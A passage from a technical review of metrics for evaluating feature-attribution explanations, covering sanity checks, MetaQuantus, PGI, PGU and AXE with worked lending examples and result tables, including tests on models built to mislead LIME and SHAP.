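The randomisation test and tests that remove parts of the image can give opposite results. Binder and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation did worse than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients under randomisation. It did better than all three when the researchers blurred image regions and compared the attributions with the changes in the output. At least one of these metrics must be misleading as a general measure of quality, so the metrics need testing too.

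### Do metrics rank explainers consistently?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne et al., 2019) tested three metrics that rely on the model's output rather than a reference explanation.

- Faithfulness replaces one pixel at a time. It is the correlation between the pixels' attributions and the resulting drops in the model's output.
- MoRF (most relevant first) replaces pixels cumulatively from the highest attribution down and averages the drop. Higher is better.
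- LeRF (least relevant first) starts from the lowest attribution. Lower is better.

One study compared four explainers, with an edge detector as a baseline, on one network and 10,000 test images. It replaced pixels with either the dataset's average colour or random colours. This choice shouldn't affect which explainer ranks first, but under MoRF (most relevant first), gradient times input ranked first with the average colour and SHAP ranked first with random colours.

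LeRF reversed MoRF's ranking. Edge detection and deep Taylor decomposition, an explainer that gives only positive attributions, scored best, and gradient times input scored worst. An edge map is the same for every network, so one of the best scores went to an attribution that contains no information about the network being explained. Tomsett and colleagues explain that edge maps give low values to large areas of uniform colour, where replacing pixels removes little that the network needs.

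Gradient times input and SHAP did worse than random orderings under LeRF. This may be partly because LeRF first removes the pixels with the most negative attributions, not those with attributions closest to zero. Removing evidence against a class should raise the output, but the network was already over 99% confident on 59% of the images, so the output for those images could barely rise. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of at most 80%, both explainers did better than random orderings.

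Tomsett and colleagues then checked whether each metric ranks the explainers in the same order from image to image. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the order is always the same and 0 if it varies as much as chance would predict. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. These are the values without the edge detector, with 100 pixels replaced for MoRF and LeRF:

| Metric | Average colour | Random colours |
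|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| MoRF | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| LeRF | 0.23 | 0.28 |

The highest value in any setting was 0.48, for MoRF with the edge detector included. These results suggest that the explainer with the best average may not be the best for a particular image. Tomsett and colleagues studied only one network and note that other models may give different results.

A low alpha is less clearly a fault in the metric. One explainer may be better than another on one image and worse on the next, and a metric that detected this would get a low alpha. A metric with a fixed optimum can also get a high alpha. For both of the lender's applicants, RC against the coefficients ranks the gradient above gradient times input. This ranking is perfectly consistent, but the metric fails datapoint dependence. Tomsett and colleagues write that a valid metric must be reliable, but this doesn't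 follow if reliability means ranking the explainers the same way for every image.

Across images, Faithfulness had correlations of 0.00 to 0.34 with MoRF, depending on the explainer, and −0.09 to −0.22 with LeRF. A high Faithfulness and a low LeRF are both good, so the negative values indicate agreement, unless Tomsett and colleagues reversed LeRF's sign first, which they don't mention. They present these values as a sign of inconsistency. By the same logic, the correlation of 0.77 between MoRF and LeRF for SHAP indicates strong disagreement. A likely reason is that some predictions collapse whichever pixels one replaces, which raises both scores. MoRF and LeRF would then partly measure how fragile the prediction is.

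### Faithful attributions against random ones

According to Shanklin and colleagues, Chan and colleagues compare metrics by how often each one scores a faithful explanation above a random one. A sound metric should do so nearly every time.

The result depends on what counts as faithful, as it did on logistic regression, where random attributions sometimes beat exact ones. The example of the lender's second applicant, who has no debt, shows how much. Income and debt rank highest by her gradient, but income and years in job rank highest by her exact contributions. A random ranking is equally likely to put any of the six pairs of features on top. The table gives the chance that each metric scores the correct attribution above, level with or below a random one at $K = 2$, with the coefficients as the reference for FA.

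| Metric | Correct attribution | Above random | Level | Below random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FA | Gradient | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| FA | Contributions | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| PGI | Gradient | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| PGI | Contributions | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

FA and PGI do equally well if the gradient is taken as the faithful explanation. If the contributions are taken as faithful instead, PGI still scores them above a random ranking two thirds of the time, but FA does no better than chance. Even a good result shows only that the metric can separate a correct attribution from a random one, which is much easier than separating two plausible ones.

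### Slight and severe disturbances

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) presents MetaQuantus, a framework meant to test metrics without assuming that any attribution is correct. MetaQuantus adds noise to the input or to the model's weights, either slight enough to leave the predicted class unchanged or severe enough to change it. It typically multiplies each weight by a random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.001 for slight noise or 2 for severe noise. The explainers then produce new attributions, and the metric scores those too.

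Hedström and colleagues expect a sound metric to hold steady under slight noise and react to severe noise. They combine four numbers between 0 and 1:

- the average p-value of a statistical test that compares the scores before and after slight noise, where a high value means similar scores;
- one minus the same average for severe noise;
- the share of explainers that keep their rank under slight noise;
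- the share of scores that get worse under severe noise.

The metric's overall score is the mean of the four, and 1 is ideal. They tested ten metrics with three explainers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Only two of the ten have a fixed reference, which is the region of the image that shows the labelled object. Pointing Game checks whether the highest attribution falls inside that region, and Relevance Mass Accuracy measures the share of the attribution inside it.

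The table shows six of the ten metrics, with ranges that cover noise on the input and noise on the weights. Pixel-Flipping replaces pixels in order of attribution, much like MoRF. Faithfulness Correlation, which favoured contributions on a linear model, is applied here to sets of pixels. Complexity measures only how widely an attribution spreads over the pixels. The last row gives the calculated average score for a metric that returns random numbers.

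| Metric | Fixed reference | Ranks kept, slight noise | Worse scores, severe noise | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Flipping | No | 0.71–0.72 | 0.57–0.86 | 0.70 |
| Weight randomisation test | No | 0.95–0.97 | 0.54–0.72 | 0.70 |
| Relevance Mass Accuracy | Yes | 0.75–0.77 | 0.36–0.57 | 0.58 |
| Complexity | No | 1.00 | 0.12–0.23 | 0.56 |
| Pointing Game | Yes | 0.90–0.94 | 0.03–0.20 | 0.54 |
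| Faithfulness Correlation | No | 0.33–0.34 | 0.47–0.55 | 0.48 |
| Random numbers | No | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Faithfulness Correlation's rankings of explainers are barely distinguishable from random ones. Under noise too slight to change the prediction, its rankings of three explainers agreed on almost exactly a third of the ranks, which is the agreement expected between two random orderings. This is the clearest negative result in the study, and it holds regardless of which attribution is correct.

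Pointing Game has the opposite problem. Its ranks hardly change under slight noise, but severe noise worsens its scores at most 20% of the time. This is probably because it scores each attribution only as a hit or a miss, so the score rarely changes, and a miss can't get any worse.

An overall score of 1 is practically impossible. If slight noise moves a metric's scores up as often as down, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5, which limits the overall score to about 0.88. Most of the ten metrics are near 0.5 on this component. Hedström and colleagues' finding that no metric performs optimally therefore partly results from how they calculate the score.

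The requirement for severe noise is more doubtful. Suppose a metric measures correctness perfectly and every explainer in the comparison is exact. After severe noise, the explainers return the correct attributions for the altered model, and the metric gives them the same perfect scores as before. For example, under the agreement metrics, the gradient on a logistic model scores 1 against the new coefficients however much they change. MetaQuantus would count this as a failure to react. The perfect metric would get 1 on both components for slight noise and 0 on both for severe noise, or 0.5 overall. That is lower than the score of Complexity, which doesn't measure correctness at all.

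A metric can also react for reasons unrelated to whether the attributions are correct. After adding severe noise, Hedström and colleagues still explain the class that the model originally predicted. The output for that class has usually fallen, so any metric based on further drops in the output is likely to change. The explainers also produce new attributions each time, so a metric with a fixed reference can react simply because the attributions have changed.

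MetaQuantus can therefore show that a metric is unstable, or that its scores don't respond to a severe change. If the scores do respond, an evaluator would still need to know which attribution is correct for each model to tell whether the metric now scores that attribution best.

### Models with a known answer

There is usually no known correct attribution to check a metric against, so Miró-Nicolau and colleagues test metrics on transparent models, where the evaluator can work out the correct attribution from the model itself. A sound metric should give that attribution the best possible score.

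A simple rule shows how a metric can fail this kind of test. Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant 0.6 points for high income, high savings or both, adds 0.4 points for many years in the job, and ignores debt. An applicant with high income, high savings and many years in the job gets 1 point. Relative to an applicant with none of these, the exact Shapley values are 0.3 for income, 0.3 for savings, 0.4 for years in the job and 0 for debt.

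Faithfulness removes one feature at a time. Removing income doesn't change the output, because the applicant still has high savings, and removing savings doesn't change it either. Removing years in job lowers the output by 0.4. The correlation between the Shapley values and these changes is only 0.58. An attribution that gives all the credit to years in job has a correlation of 1, although income and savings together account for 0.6 of the 1 point.

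An attribution of 0.4 for years in job and 0 for everything else could also be considered correct, if it is meant to show what happens when a single feature is removed. As with coefficients and contributions, the evaluator still has to choose what the attribution should measure. The gradient would give yet another answer, because it is zero almost everywhere when the output changes only at the thresholds.

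### Metrics on tabular data

Feature ablation, an explainer that works just like this metric, replaces one feature at a time with a baseline value and returns the change in the output. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino et al., 2026) compares it with LIME and SHAP on 32 datasets, using logistic regression and two kinds of tree-based model. The results are grouped by the models' F1 score, a measure of predictive performance. Average Faithfulness in these groups ranged from 0.79 to 0.99 for feature ablation, 0.21 to 0.57 for SHAP, and −0.10 to 0.50 for LIME.

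Pereira and colleagues suspect that feature ablation does so well because the explainer and the metric use the same logic, and they are very probably right. If both used the same baseline value, the attributions would equal the changes that the metric measures, and the correlation would be exactly 1. The result is therefore weak evidence that feature ablation is better than SHAP, just as the gradient's perfect scores against coefficients are weak evidence that the gradient is a good explainer.

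Their other metric of faithfulness, Selectivity, removes features cumulatively in order of importance. It hardly separates the three explainers compared (feature ablation, LIME and SHAP). Within any group, their averages differ by at most 0.04, while the averages across groups range from 0.28 to 0.64. The dataset and the model therefore affect Selectivity far more than the choice of explainer does. The comparison doesn't include a random explainer, which would show whether these small differences mean anything.

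Two more of their metrics measure how much an attribution changes when the input changes slightly. LIME's average stability was usually much higher than SHAP's. But an explainer that returns the same vector for every input gets a perfect score on both metrics, as it does on BAM's IIR, so neither metric can be used to tell whether an attribution fits the model.

None of the metrics in this study has a fixed reference, so removing the reference isn't enough to make a metric separate good attributions from bad ones. It doesn't make metrics agree with each other either. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr et al., 2023) compared faithfulness metrics on tabular classification problems and found that they disagree about which explanations are most faithful. In an image example from Hedström and colleagues, Faithfulness Correlation and Pixel-Flipping each rank three explainers,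 and one ranks the gradient first while the other ranks it last.

Metrics can also conflict because they test different readings of an explanation, as infidelity and faithfulness correlation do. Shanklin and colleagues discuss another such pair, for explanations that select a few features instead of scoring all of them. Sufficiency keeps only the selected features and records how much the output drops, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness removes the selected features instead, so a larger drop is better. In the example with income, savings and years in job, suppose an explanation may select only one feature:

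| Selected feature | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.4 | 0 |
| Years in job | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Income ranks higher on sufficiency, because income alone earns 0.6 points and years in job alone earns 0.4. Years in job ranks higher on comprehensiveness, because savings can replace income but nothing can replace years in job. Sufficiency is the metric for an applicant who wants to know which single strength earned the most points, and comprehensiveness is the one for an applicant who is about to change jobs.

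## Perturbation metrics and AXE, tested on disguised models

PGI and PGU measure how far the model's output moves under noise, so the best-scoring attribution can change when the model changes. If the lender swapped the sizes of the coefficients for income and debt, noise on debt would move the score most, and PGI at $K = 1$ would favour attributions that rank debt first.

For some models, the best attribution also changes with the datapoint, but for a logistic model with continuous features it doesn't. Noise on a feature whose coefficient is larger in absolute value moves the output more for every applicant, so PGI always gives the best score to the attribution that ranks features in that order. FA has the same fixed optimum when the coefficients are its reference.

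For other models, PGI depends on the datapoint. Suppose a lender approves applicants whose income is above 0.5 and whose debt is below 0.5. PGI at $K = 1$ is then the probability that adding OpenXAI's noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.1, to the top feature reverses the decision.

| Applicant's income and debt | PGI with income first | PGI with debt first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 and 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.00003 |
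| 0.90 and 0.48 | 0.00003 | 0.42 |

One such pair of applicants is enough to satisfy datapoint dependence, so Rawal and colleagues are right that PGI can pass. But it passes because of the model, just as the agreement metrics pass or fail because of the reference.

### Noise can create impossible applicants

In the data with separate columns for total income and the bonus it includes, an applicant might have an income value of 0.25 and a bonus value of 0.20. Adding noise to that income makes it smaller than the bonus 31% of the time. No real applicant has a bonus larger than their total income, so nothing in training pushed the model to handle such a case sensibly.

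Sarpong and Commey call a model's behaviour on inputs far from the real data extrapolation. They cite Hooker and colleagues, who say that an attribution can appear successful entirely because the model performs poorly on altered inputs. In an extreme case from the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), Fake-CAM, a plainly wrong attribution for images, can outscore leading explainers on existing metrics.

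One remedy is to draw the altered inputs from a generative model, which produces examples that resemble the real data. Sarpong and Commey call this the principled fix but point out that the evaluator then has to validate the generative model too.

Rawal and colleagues address this problem with a third requirement, on-manifold evaluation. An attribution's score should stay the same if the model's outputs change only on inputs unlike the real data. PGI and PGU fail this requirement because both depend on the model's outputs for noisy copies of the input.

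It's less clear that every metric should pass. An applicant who asks what would have happened with slightly less debt is asking about an altered input. According to Shanklin and colleagues, an evaluator has to justify which inputs a metric compares, which of the model's responses count in an explanation's favour, and how to combine those responses into one score. Adding noise to the inputs may suit a question about small changes, but it's a poor choice if it mostly produces applicants who couldn't exist.

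### An explainer that is optimal by construction

Rawal and colleagues also argue that perturbation metrics have favourite explainers. They consider metrics that treat the attribution $a$ as a linear approximation of the model around the datapoint $x$. Such a metric compares the approximation with the model's actual outputs at nearby points $z$ and adds up the errors:

$$\ell(a) = \sum_{z \in \mathcal{N}(x)} F\big(f(z),\; f(x) + a \cdot (z - x)\big),$$

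where $\mathcal{N}(x)$ is the set of nearby points and $F$ measures the error. Now define an explainer that returns the $a$ with the smallest total error. No other explainer can beat it on this metric. With squared errors and Gaussian noise, this explainer is LIME. As the noise shrinks, it becomes the gradient. With SHAP's way of choosing and weighting the nearby points, it becomes SHAP.

The argument is sound for explanation infidelity, which has this form. Rawal and colleagues extend the argument to PGI, which they call interchangeable with LIME apart from its use of absolute errors. This extension doesn't follow, because PGI uses the attribution only to choose which features receive noise and never compares $a \cdot (z - x)$ with the model's output.

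For example, the model $f(x) = x_1^2 + 0.01\,x_2$ has gradient $(0, 0.01)$ at the datapoint $(0, 0)$. LIME's coefficients are the same on average, because positive and negative noise on $x_1$ have the same effect on the output and cancel in the linear fit. Both explainers therefore rank $x_2$ first. But noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes the output by 0.01 on average when added to $x_1$, and by only 0.0008 when added to $x_2$. PGI at $K = 1$ therefore scores an attribution that ranks $x_1$ first above those of LIME and the gradient.

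PGI still has an optimal explainer, but a different one. At $K = 1$, this explainer adds noise to each feature separately and ranks the features by the average change in the output. When the model is smooth with clear slopes and the noise is very small, this ranking matches the ranking by absolute gradient, so Rawal and colleagues are right about that limit.

Zhou and Shah (2022) study this property more generally in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*. An explanation $e^*$ solves a metric $m$ at input $x$ if $m(x, e^*) \ge m(x, e)$ for every other explanation $e$. For example, occlusion, the text version of feature ablation, solves any metric that rank-correlates attributions with the effects of removing single words.

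Zhou and Shah don't consider this a defect. If a metric measures the quality of an explanation, they ask, why use any explainer other than the one that optimises it? They tested the idea on a sentiment classifier for movie reviews, optimising the difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The sentences averaged 19 words, too many to try every order, so they used beam search, which builds the ranking one word at a time and keeps only the best partial rankings at each step.

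| Explainer | Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency (higher is better) | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 100 partial rankings kept | 0.720 | 4.37 |
| Beam search, one partial ranking kept | 0.697 | 0.38 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 4.75 |
| SHAP | 0.578 | – |
| Random | 0.006 | – |

Zhou and Shah checked whether the search exploits quirks of the target metric and found little sign that it does. The search explainer also needed to remove the fewest words to reverse the classifier's decision, 25.2% of them compared with 28.1% for LIME. Zhou and Shah then gave sentences random labels and inserted words that revealed the label, as in the earlier test with watermarks. With short insertions, the search explainer and LIME both found every inserted word. On harder variants, the search explainer's precision ranged from 0.54 to 0.92, and LIME's from 0.54 to 0.84.

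Nobody can solve a metric of this last kind directly, because only the experimenter knows which words matter. Zhou and Shah call this knowledge privileged information. A logistic model's coefficients are not privileged when used as a reference, because any explainer with access to the model's gradient can recover their order and signs.

Other researchers have also optimised explanations for these metrics. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) searches for explanations that score well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and *DeepFaith* (2025) trains an explainer on ten faithfulness metrics at once.

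Any metric that an evaluator can compute from the model and the data, including AXE, has an optimal explainer, so having one isn't a special weakness of PGI. Metrics are better judged by whether their optimal explanation is the one the user needs.

### Four clusters and a distant decision boundary

Rawal and colleagues' main example against PGI has two features and four clusters of 5,000 points each, centred at $Q = (2, 2)$, $R = (-2, 2)$, $S = (-2, -2)$ and $T = (2, -2)$. The model outputs 1 if $x_1 > 0$ and 0 otherwise, so it ignores $x_2$. For the datapoint at $Q$, an attribution that ranks $x_1$ first should score better than one that ranks $x_2$ first.

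Noise on $x_2$ never changes the output, so the wrong attribution always has a PGI of 0. Noise on $x_1$ changes the output only if it moves the point by more than 2 to the left. The correct attribution's PGI is the probability of that happening:

| Standard deviation of the noise | PGI with $x_1$ first | PGI with $x_2$ first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00003 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.023 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0 |
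| 4 | 0.31 | 0 |

With 100 noisy copies and a standard deviation of 0.5, PGI is almost certain to be 0 for both attributions. Even with a standard deviation of 1, there is a 10% chance that no copy crosses the boundary, so the attributions tie. More noise breaks the tie but also produces more points in the sparse regions between and beyond the clusters. Rawal and colleagues add that an evaluator would need to know which explanation to expect to choose the right amount of noise.

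This example overstates the problem with PGI. PGI stays at zero because the model outputs only 0 or 1, whereas OpenXAI computes PGI from the predicted probability. If the model returned the probability $1/(1+e^{-x_1})$, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would give the correct attribution a PGI of about 0.008 and the wrong one a PGI of 0. Averaging over the dataset would also give the correct attribution the higher score if even a few points were near the boundary. The problem remains for a single prediction from a model whose output is constant over large regions, such as a decision tree or a fixed rule.

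### How AXE scores an attribution

AXE avoids artificial inputs by searching the dataset for similar real datapoints. For each datapoint and its attribution, it works as follows.

1. Select the $K$ features with the largest absolute attributions.
2. Find the datapoint's nearest neighbours in the dataset, measuring distance on those features only.
3. Look up the model's predictions for the neighbours and take the majority class.
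4. Record 1 if this class matches the model's prediction for the datapoint, and 0 if it doesn't.

The dataset's score is the average of these results. The selected features, and therefore the neighbours, can differ between datapoints, so a single nearest-neighbour model for the whole dataset would not test the individual attributions.

This small example has seven applicants, each with three neighbours. The lender's model approves anyone with an income above 0.5 and ignores debt. The last two columns show the AXE result at $K = 1$ for an attribution that ranks income first and for one that ranks debt first.

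| Applicant | Income | Debt | Model's decision | Income first | Debt first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | Approve | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.75 | Approve | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.90 | Approve | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.54 | 0.80 | Approve | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0.48 | 0.62 | Reject | 1 | 0 |
| F | 0.45 | 0.46 | Reject | 1 | 1 |
| G | 0.30 | 0.35 | Reject | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | | | 0.86 | 0.71 |

Applicant A's nearest neighbours by income are C, B and D, all approved, so income correctly predicts the model's decision for A. Debt predicts the wrong decision, because the nearest neighbours by debt are G, F and E, all rejected. On average, AXE correctly scores income higher than debt.

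AXE scores the wrong attribution higher for applicant D. D's three nearest neighbours by income are E, F and C, two of whom fall on the other side of the threshold. By debt, they are B, C and E, two of whom are approved. AXE therefore gives the full score to debt, which the model ignores, and zero to income, the only feature the model uses.

In this example, AXE can go wrong close to the decision boundary, while PGI gives little information far from it. With noise of 0.1, PGI gives income a score of 0.34 for applicant D and correctly gives debt 0. For applicant A, whose income is far above the threshold, both features would score 0 about 87% of the time with 100 noisy copies.

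### Predictions, neighbours and the choice of K

AXE uses the model's predictions instead of the true labels because the attribution is supposed to explain the model. If AXE used the labels, a lender could replace the model and every attribution would keep its old score, violating model dependence. In the example with seven applicants, AXE therefore uses the model's approval decisions rather than whether each applicant would have repaid.

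Rawal and colleagues justify this design with user studies in which the most useful explanations helped people predict what a model would do. AXE replaces the person with a nearest-neighbour vote. This makes the metric easy to run and repeatable, but it doesn't test whether a person could make the same prediction from the explanation.

The number of neighbours matters at the extremes. One unusual applicant can decide the result when there are very few neighbours. If the whole dataset is used, every attribution has the same majority class and therefore the same score. In the four-cluster example, the correct attribution scored higher with any number of neighbours from just above 1 to 10,000, half the dataset. On real data, Rawal and colleagues tried 1, 3, 5 and 9 neighbours, and the results broadly agreed.

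The algorithm as printed doesn't exclude a datapoint from its own neighbours. With one neighbour and no repeated values, each point's nearest neighbour would be itself, and every attribution would score 1. The hand calculation above leaves the applicant out. Evaluators should check that their software does the same, since with three neighbours the applicant would otherwise account for a third of the votes.

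An evaluator can pick one value of $K$ or combine the scores for all values as an area under the curve, as in OpenXAI. At $K = 1$, AXE checks only the top feature, whereas the combined score uses the whole feature ranking. When $K$ equals the number of features, every attribution selects the same columns and gets the same score, just as FA is always 1 there. When $K$ is 2 or more, the features' units also affect the score, because a feature with a wider range has more influence on which neighbours are nearest.

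Rawal and colleagues score single predictions inconsistently. Their algorithm can give one datapoint only 0 or 1, but in an example with one diabetes prediction, $K = 4$ and five neighbours, they report 0.4 for the gradient, 0.6 for LIME, 0.8 for Integrated Gradients and 1.0 for SHAP. These values appear to be the share of neighbours with the right prediction. The algorithm uses a majority vote, which would give LIME, Integrated Gradients and SHAP the same score of 1, so it would not produce the example's ranking of the three.

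### Ten disguised models

Rawal and colleagues tested AXE, PGI and PGU on the German Credit, COMPAS and Communities and Crime datasets. Each disguised model bases its decisions on a protected attribute, such as gender or race, but causes LIME or SHAP to wrongly report a harmless feature, called a foil, as the most important. The correct attribution puts the protected attribute first, and a sound metric should score it above any attribution that puts a foil first.

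Each cell of the table gives the score of the correct attribution, then that of the best-scoring foil. Lower is better for PGU.

| Dataset | Explainer misled | Foils | PGI | PGU | AXE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | LIME | 1 | 0.032 / 0.148 | 0.486 / 0.536 | 1.000 / 0.680 |
| German Credit | SHAP | 1 | 0.037 / 0 | 0.475 / 0.529 | 0.990 / 0.690 |
| COMPAS | LIME | 1 | 0.006 / 0 | 0.481 / 0.479 | 0.992 / 0.739 |
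| COMPAS | SHAP | 1 | 0.006 / 0.035 | 0.091 / 0.077 | 0.968 / 0.761 |
| COMPAS | LIME | 2 | 0.006 / 0.001 | 0.520 / 0.520 | 0.990 / 0.739 |
| COMPAS | SHAP | 2 | 0.005 / 0.041 | 0.104 / 0.090 | 0.956 / 0.746 |
| Communities | LIME | 1 | 0.103 / 0 | 0.479 / 0.460 | 1.000 / 0.765 |
| Communities | SHAP | 1 | 0.089 / 0.006 | 0.446 / 0.429 | 0.985 / 0.765 |
| Communities | LIME | 2 | 0.101 / 0.001 | 0.534 / 0.536 | 0.995 / 0.760 |
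| Communities | SHAP | 2 | 0.094 / 0.006 | 0.479 / 0.470 | 0.955 / 0.760 |

AXE ranked the correct attribution first for all ten models, PGI for seven and PGU for three. Rawal and colleagues combine the PGI and PGU results into a single error rate of 50%, which hides the difference between them. A metric that returned random numbers would be right half the time with one foil and a third of the time with two, which averages to 4.3 of the ten models. Its chance of being right for all ten would be about 1 in 5,000 if the cases were independent. The cases come from only three datasets, so they aren't fully independent, but AXE's result is clearly not luck.

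The evidence on PGI and PGU is weaker because many of the margins are small. On COMPAS, PGI's two successes have margins of 0.006 and 0.005. PGU's one success on Communities and Crime has a margin of 0.002, and one of its failures on COMPAS also has a margin of 0.002. The published table has no standard errors, so some of these results could reverse if the experiment were repeated. AXE's margins are larger, ranging from 0.195 to 0.320.

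Rawal and colleagues' test compares the correct attribution only with the foils, but they also report average scores for attributions that put some other feature first. If the correct attribution must also score higher than those, AXE still succeeds for all ten models, while PGI falls to four and PGU to two. For the COMPAS models that mislead LIME, these other attributions have a PGI of about 0.07, more than ten times the score of the correct one. PGI passed the original test on these models only because the foils scored even lower.

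The results only partly support Rawal and colleagues' conclusion that PGI and PGU resemble LIME and SHAP so closely that models built to mislead the explainers also mislead the metrics. If that were why PGI fails, it should do worst on the models that mislead LIME, its supposed equivalent. But it was right for four of those five models, compared with three of the five that mislead SHAP. Whether PGI fails seems to depend more on the dataset, since it was right for all four models on Communities and Crime but only two of four on COMPAS.

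The setup also favours AXE. One feature decides nearly every prediction, so people with the same value on it nearly always get the same decision. An attribution that ranks this feature first is almost guaranteed an AXE close to 1 at $K = 1$. Rawal and colleagues wrote the attributions by hand, each with one feature on top, instead of taking them from LIME or SHAP. The experiment therefore shows that AXE can identify a single decisive feature, but not that it can rank the more complicated attributions that explainers usually produce.

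A harder test would be a model that combines two features, such as one that outputs 1 on the same four clusters if $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign and 0 if they don't. At $K = 1$, the neighbours of $Q$ come from clusters $Q$ and $T$ by $x_1$, and from $Q$ and $R$ by $x_2$. Both pairs of clusters now have opposite predictions, so neither feature does better than a third feature that the model ignores. AXE finds the pair of features only at $K = 2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ together recover nearly every prediction. With enough noise, PGI would already separate both features from the ignored one at $K = 1$.

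No independent group appears to have published a test of AXE or a reply to the argument behind it. The same team (Rawal and colleagues) repeats these ten results in its 2026 paper and calls AXE invulnerable to this kind of disguise. The formula supports this in one sense, because AXE uses the model's predictions only for real datapoints, so changes to the model's behaviour on other inputs can't affect the score.

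### AXE under the standard set for other metrics

AXE meets both of the 2025 requirements. In the four-cluster example, replacing the model with one that checks $x_2 > 0$ would reverse which attribution scores best, so AXE satisfies model dependence. AXE scores different attributions best for applicants A and D, so it also satisfies datapoint dependence. But the lender's model uses only income for both applicants. AXE satisfies datapoint dependence here because it is wrong about D, so meeting that requirement isn't evidence that a metric is right about each datapoint.

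AXE also has the poor resolution that Rawal and colleagues criticise in the agreement metrics. With two features and $K = 1$, its result depends only on whether $|i_1|$ or $|i_2|$ is larger, so it can take at most two values at any datapoint. The attributions (0.7, 0.3), (0.51, 0.50) and (1000, 0.001) always get the same score. If large regions of equal score are a reason to reject SRA, which separates three levels at $K = 2$, they are also a reason to reject AXE.

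AXE ignores signs, so (0.7, 0.3) and (−0.7, −0.3) always get the same score. This is a serious limitation for audits of discrimination, because AXE can't distinguish an attribution in which being a woman helped an applicant from one in which it hurt her by the same amount.

AXE is meaningless for a model that gives everyone the same prediction, because every neighbour then has the right class and every attribution gets a perfect score, including one from the random explainer. AXE therefore has a fixed optimum for all datapoints and for both the model that approves everyone and the model that rejects everyone.

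Less extreme imbalance raises the floor, which is the score of an uninformative attribution. Suppose the top feature has no relation to the prediction, so the neighbours are effectively a random sample. The expected AXE is then:

| Share of the larger class | One neighbour | Five neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Rawal and colleagues write that uninformative explanations have an AXE near 0.5, but this holds only for balanced predictions. In their experiment, attributions that ranked neither the protected attribute nor a foil first averaged about 0.53 on COMPAS, 0.62 on German Credit and between 0.78 and 0.79 on Communities and Crime. A score of 0.79 would therefore be well above the average for such attributions on COMPAS but about equal to it on Communities and Crime.

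Imbalance can't be the only reason for these differences. In the COMPAS model with one foil that misleads LIME, the foil scores 0.739 and the other features average 0.534, even though the model's predictions are the same for both. Each feature's chance score therefore needs to be checked separately, for instance by shuffling that feature's column and recomputing AXE.

AXE also can't distinguish features that the model uses from features that are only correlated with them. Suppose the data contained only clusters $Q$ and $S$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both positive or both negative. The model that checks $x_1 > 0$ ignores $x_2$, but the neighbours by either feature would have the right prediction, so an attribution to either feature would score 1. More generally, two models with identical predictions on the dataset always get identical AXE scores.

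### Optimising AXE directly

Zhou and Shah's result also applies to AXE. The metric uses only the dataset, the model's predictions and the order of the features, all of which an explainer can have. An explainer can therefore try different features for each datapoint and keep one that gives the right vote. If the score combines several values of $K$, it can also use beam search, because each value of $K$ adds its own term to the total.

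Their encouraging findings about the resulting explanations may not carry over to AXE. In the example with seven applicants, AXE is highest when the top feature is income for A and E, debt for D, and either one for the others. These choices score a perfect 1, while attributions that correctly put income first for everyone score 0.86. The optimum is wrong about D and doesn't settle the order for B, C, F and G. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output drops, which gives a search more information than a vote that is only right or wrong.

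Related research calls this problem leakage, where the choice of features itself reveals the label. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that, if the features fully determine the label, a learned selector can encode it by choosing at most one feature per datapoint. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) describes a digit-recognition case where selecting one pixel per image was enough to keep accuracy optimal. Few people would accept that pixel as an explanation of why the image shows a 3 and not an 8.

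Explainers usually know the predicted class, and *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that an attribution computed for that class can make the class look more likely than it is. AXE uses a separate predictor to judge the selected features, but that isn't always enough protection. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues found in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) that explanations that encode the label can inflate the scores of EVAL-X, another metric that uses a separate predictor.

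AXE's results are therefore easiest to trust when the explainer had no access to the metric, as with standard LIME or SHAP, or when the evaluator fixes the candidate attributions in advance, as Rawal and colleagues did. If a lender supplies its own attributions knowing that an auditor will score them with AXE, a high score is much weaker evidence that the attributions describe the model.

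## Equally accurate models that use different features

Models can be hard to tell apart even when no one has disguised them, because ordinary training often produces several that make nearly the same predictions from different features. Suppose the lender's applicants with high incomes nearly always have high savings. A model that uses only income and a model that uses only savings would then approve almost the same people.

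The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Researchers differ on how similar models' performance must be to belong to the same Rashomon set. Some include every model whose error is within a fixed percentage of the lowest error found, and others set an accuracy threshold. In their 2026 paper, Rawal and colleagues require the models to make similar predictions, which is stricter because two models that are each 90% accurate on yes/no decisions can disagree on up to 20% of datapoints by getting different ones wrong.

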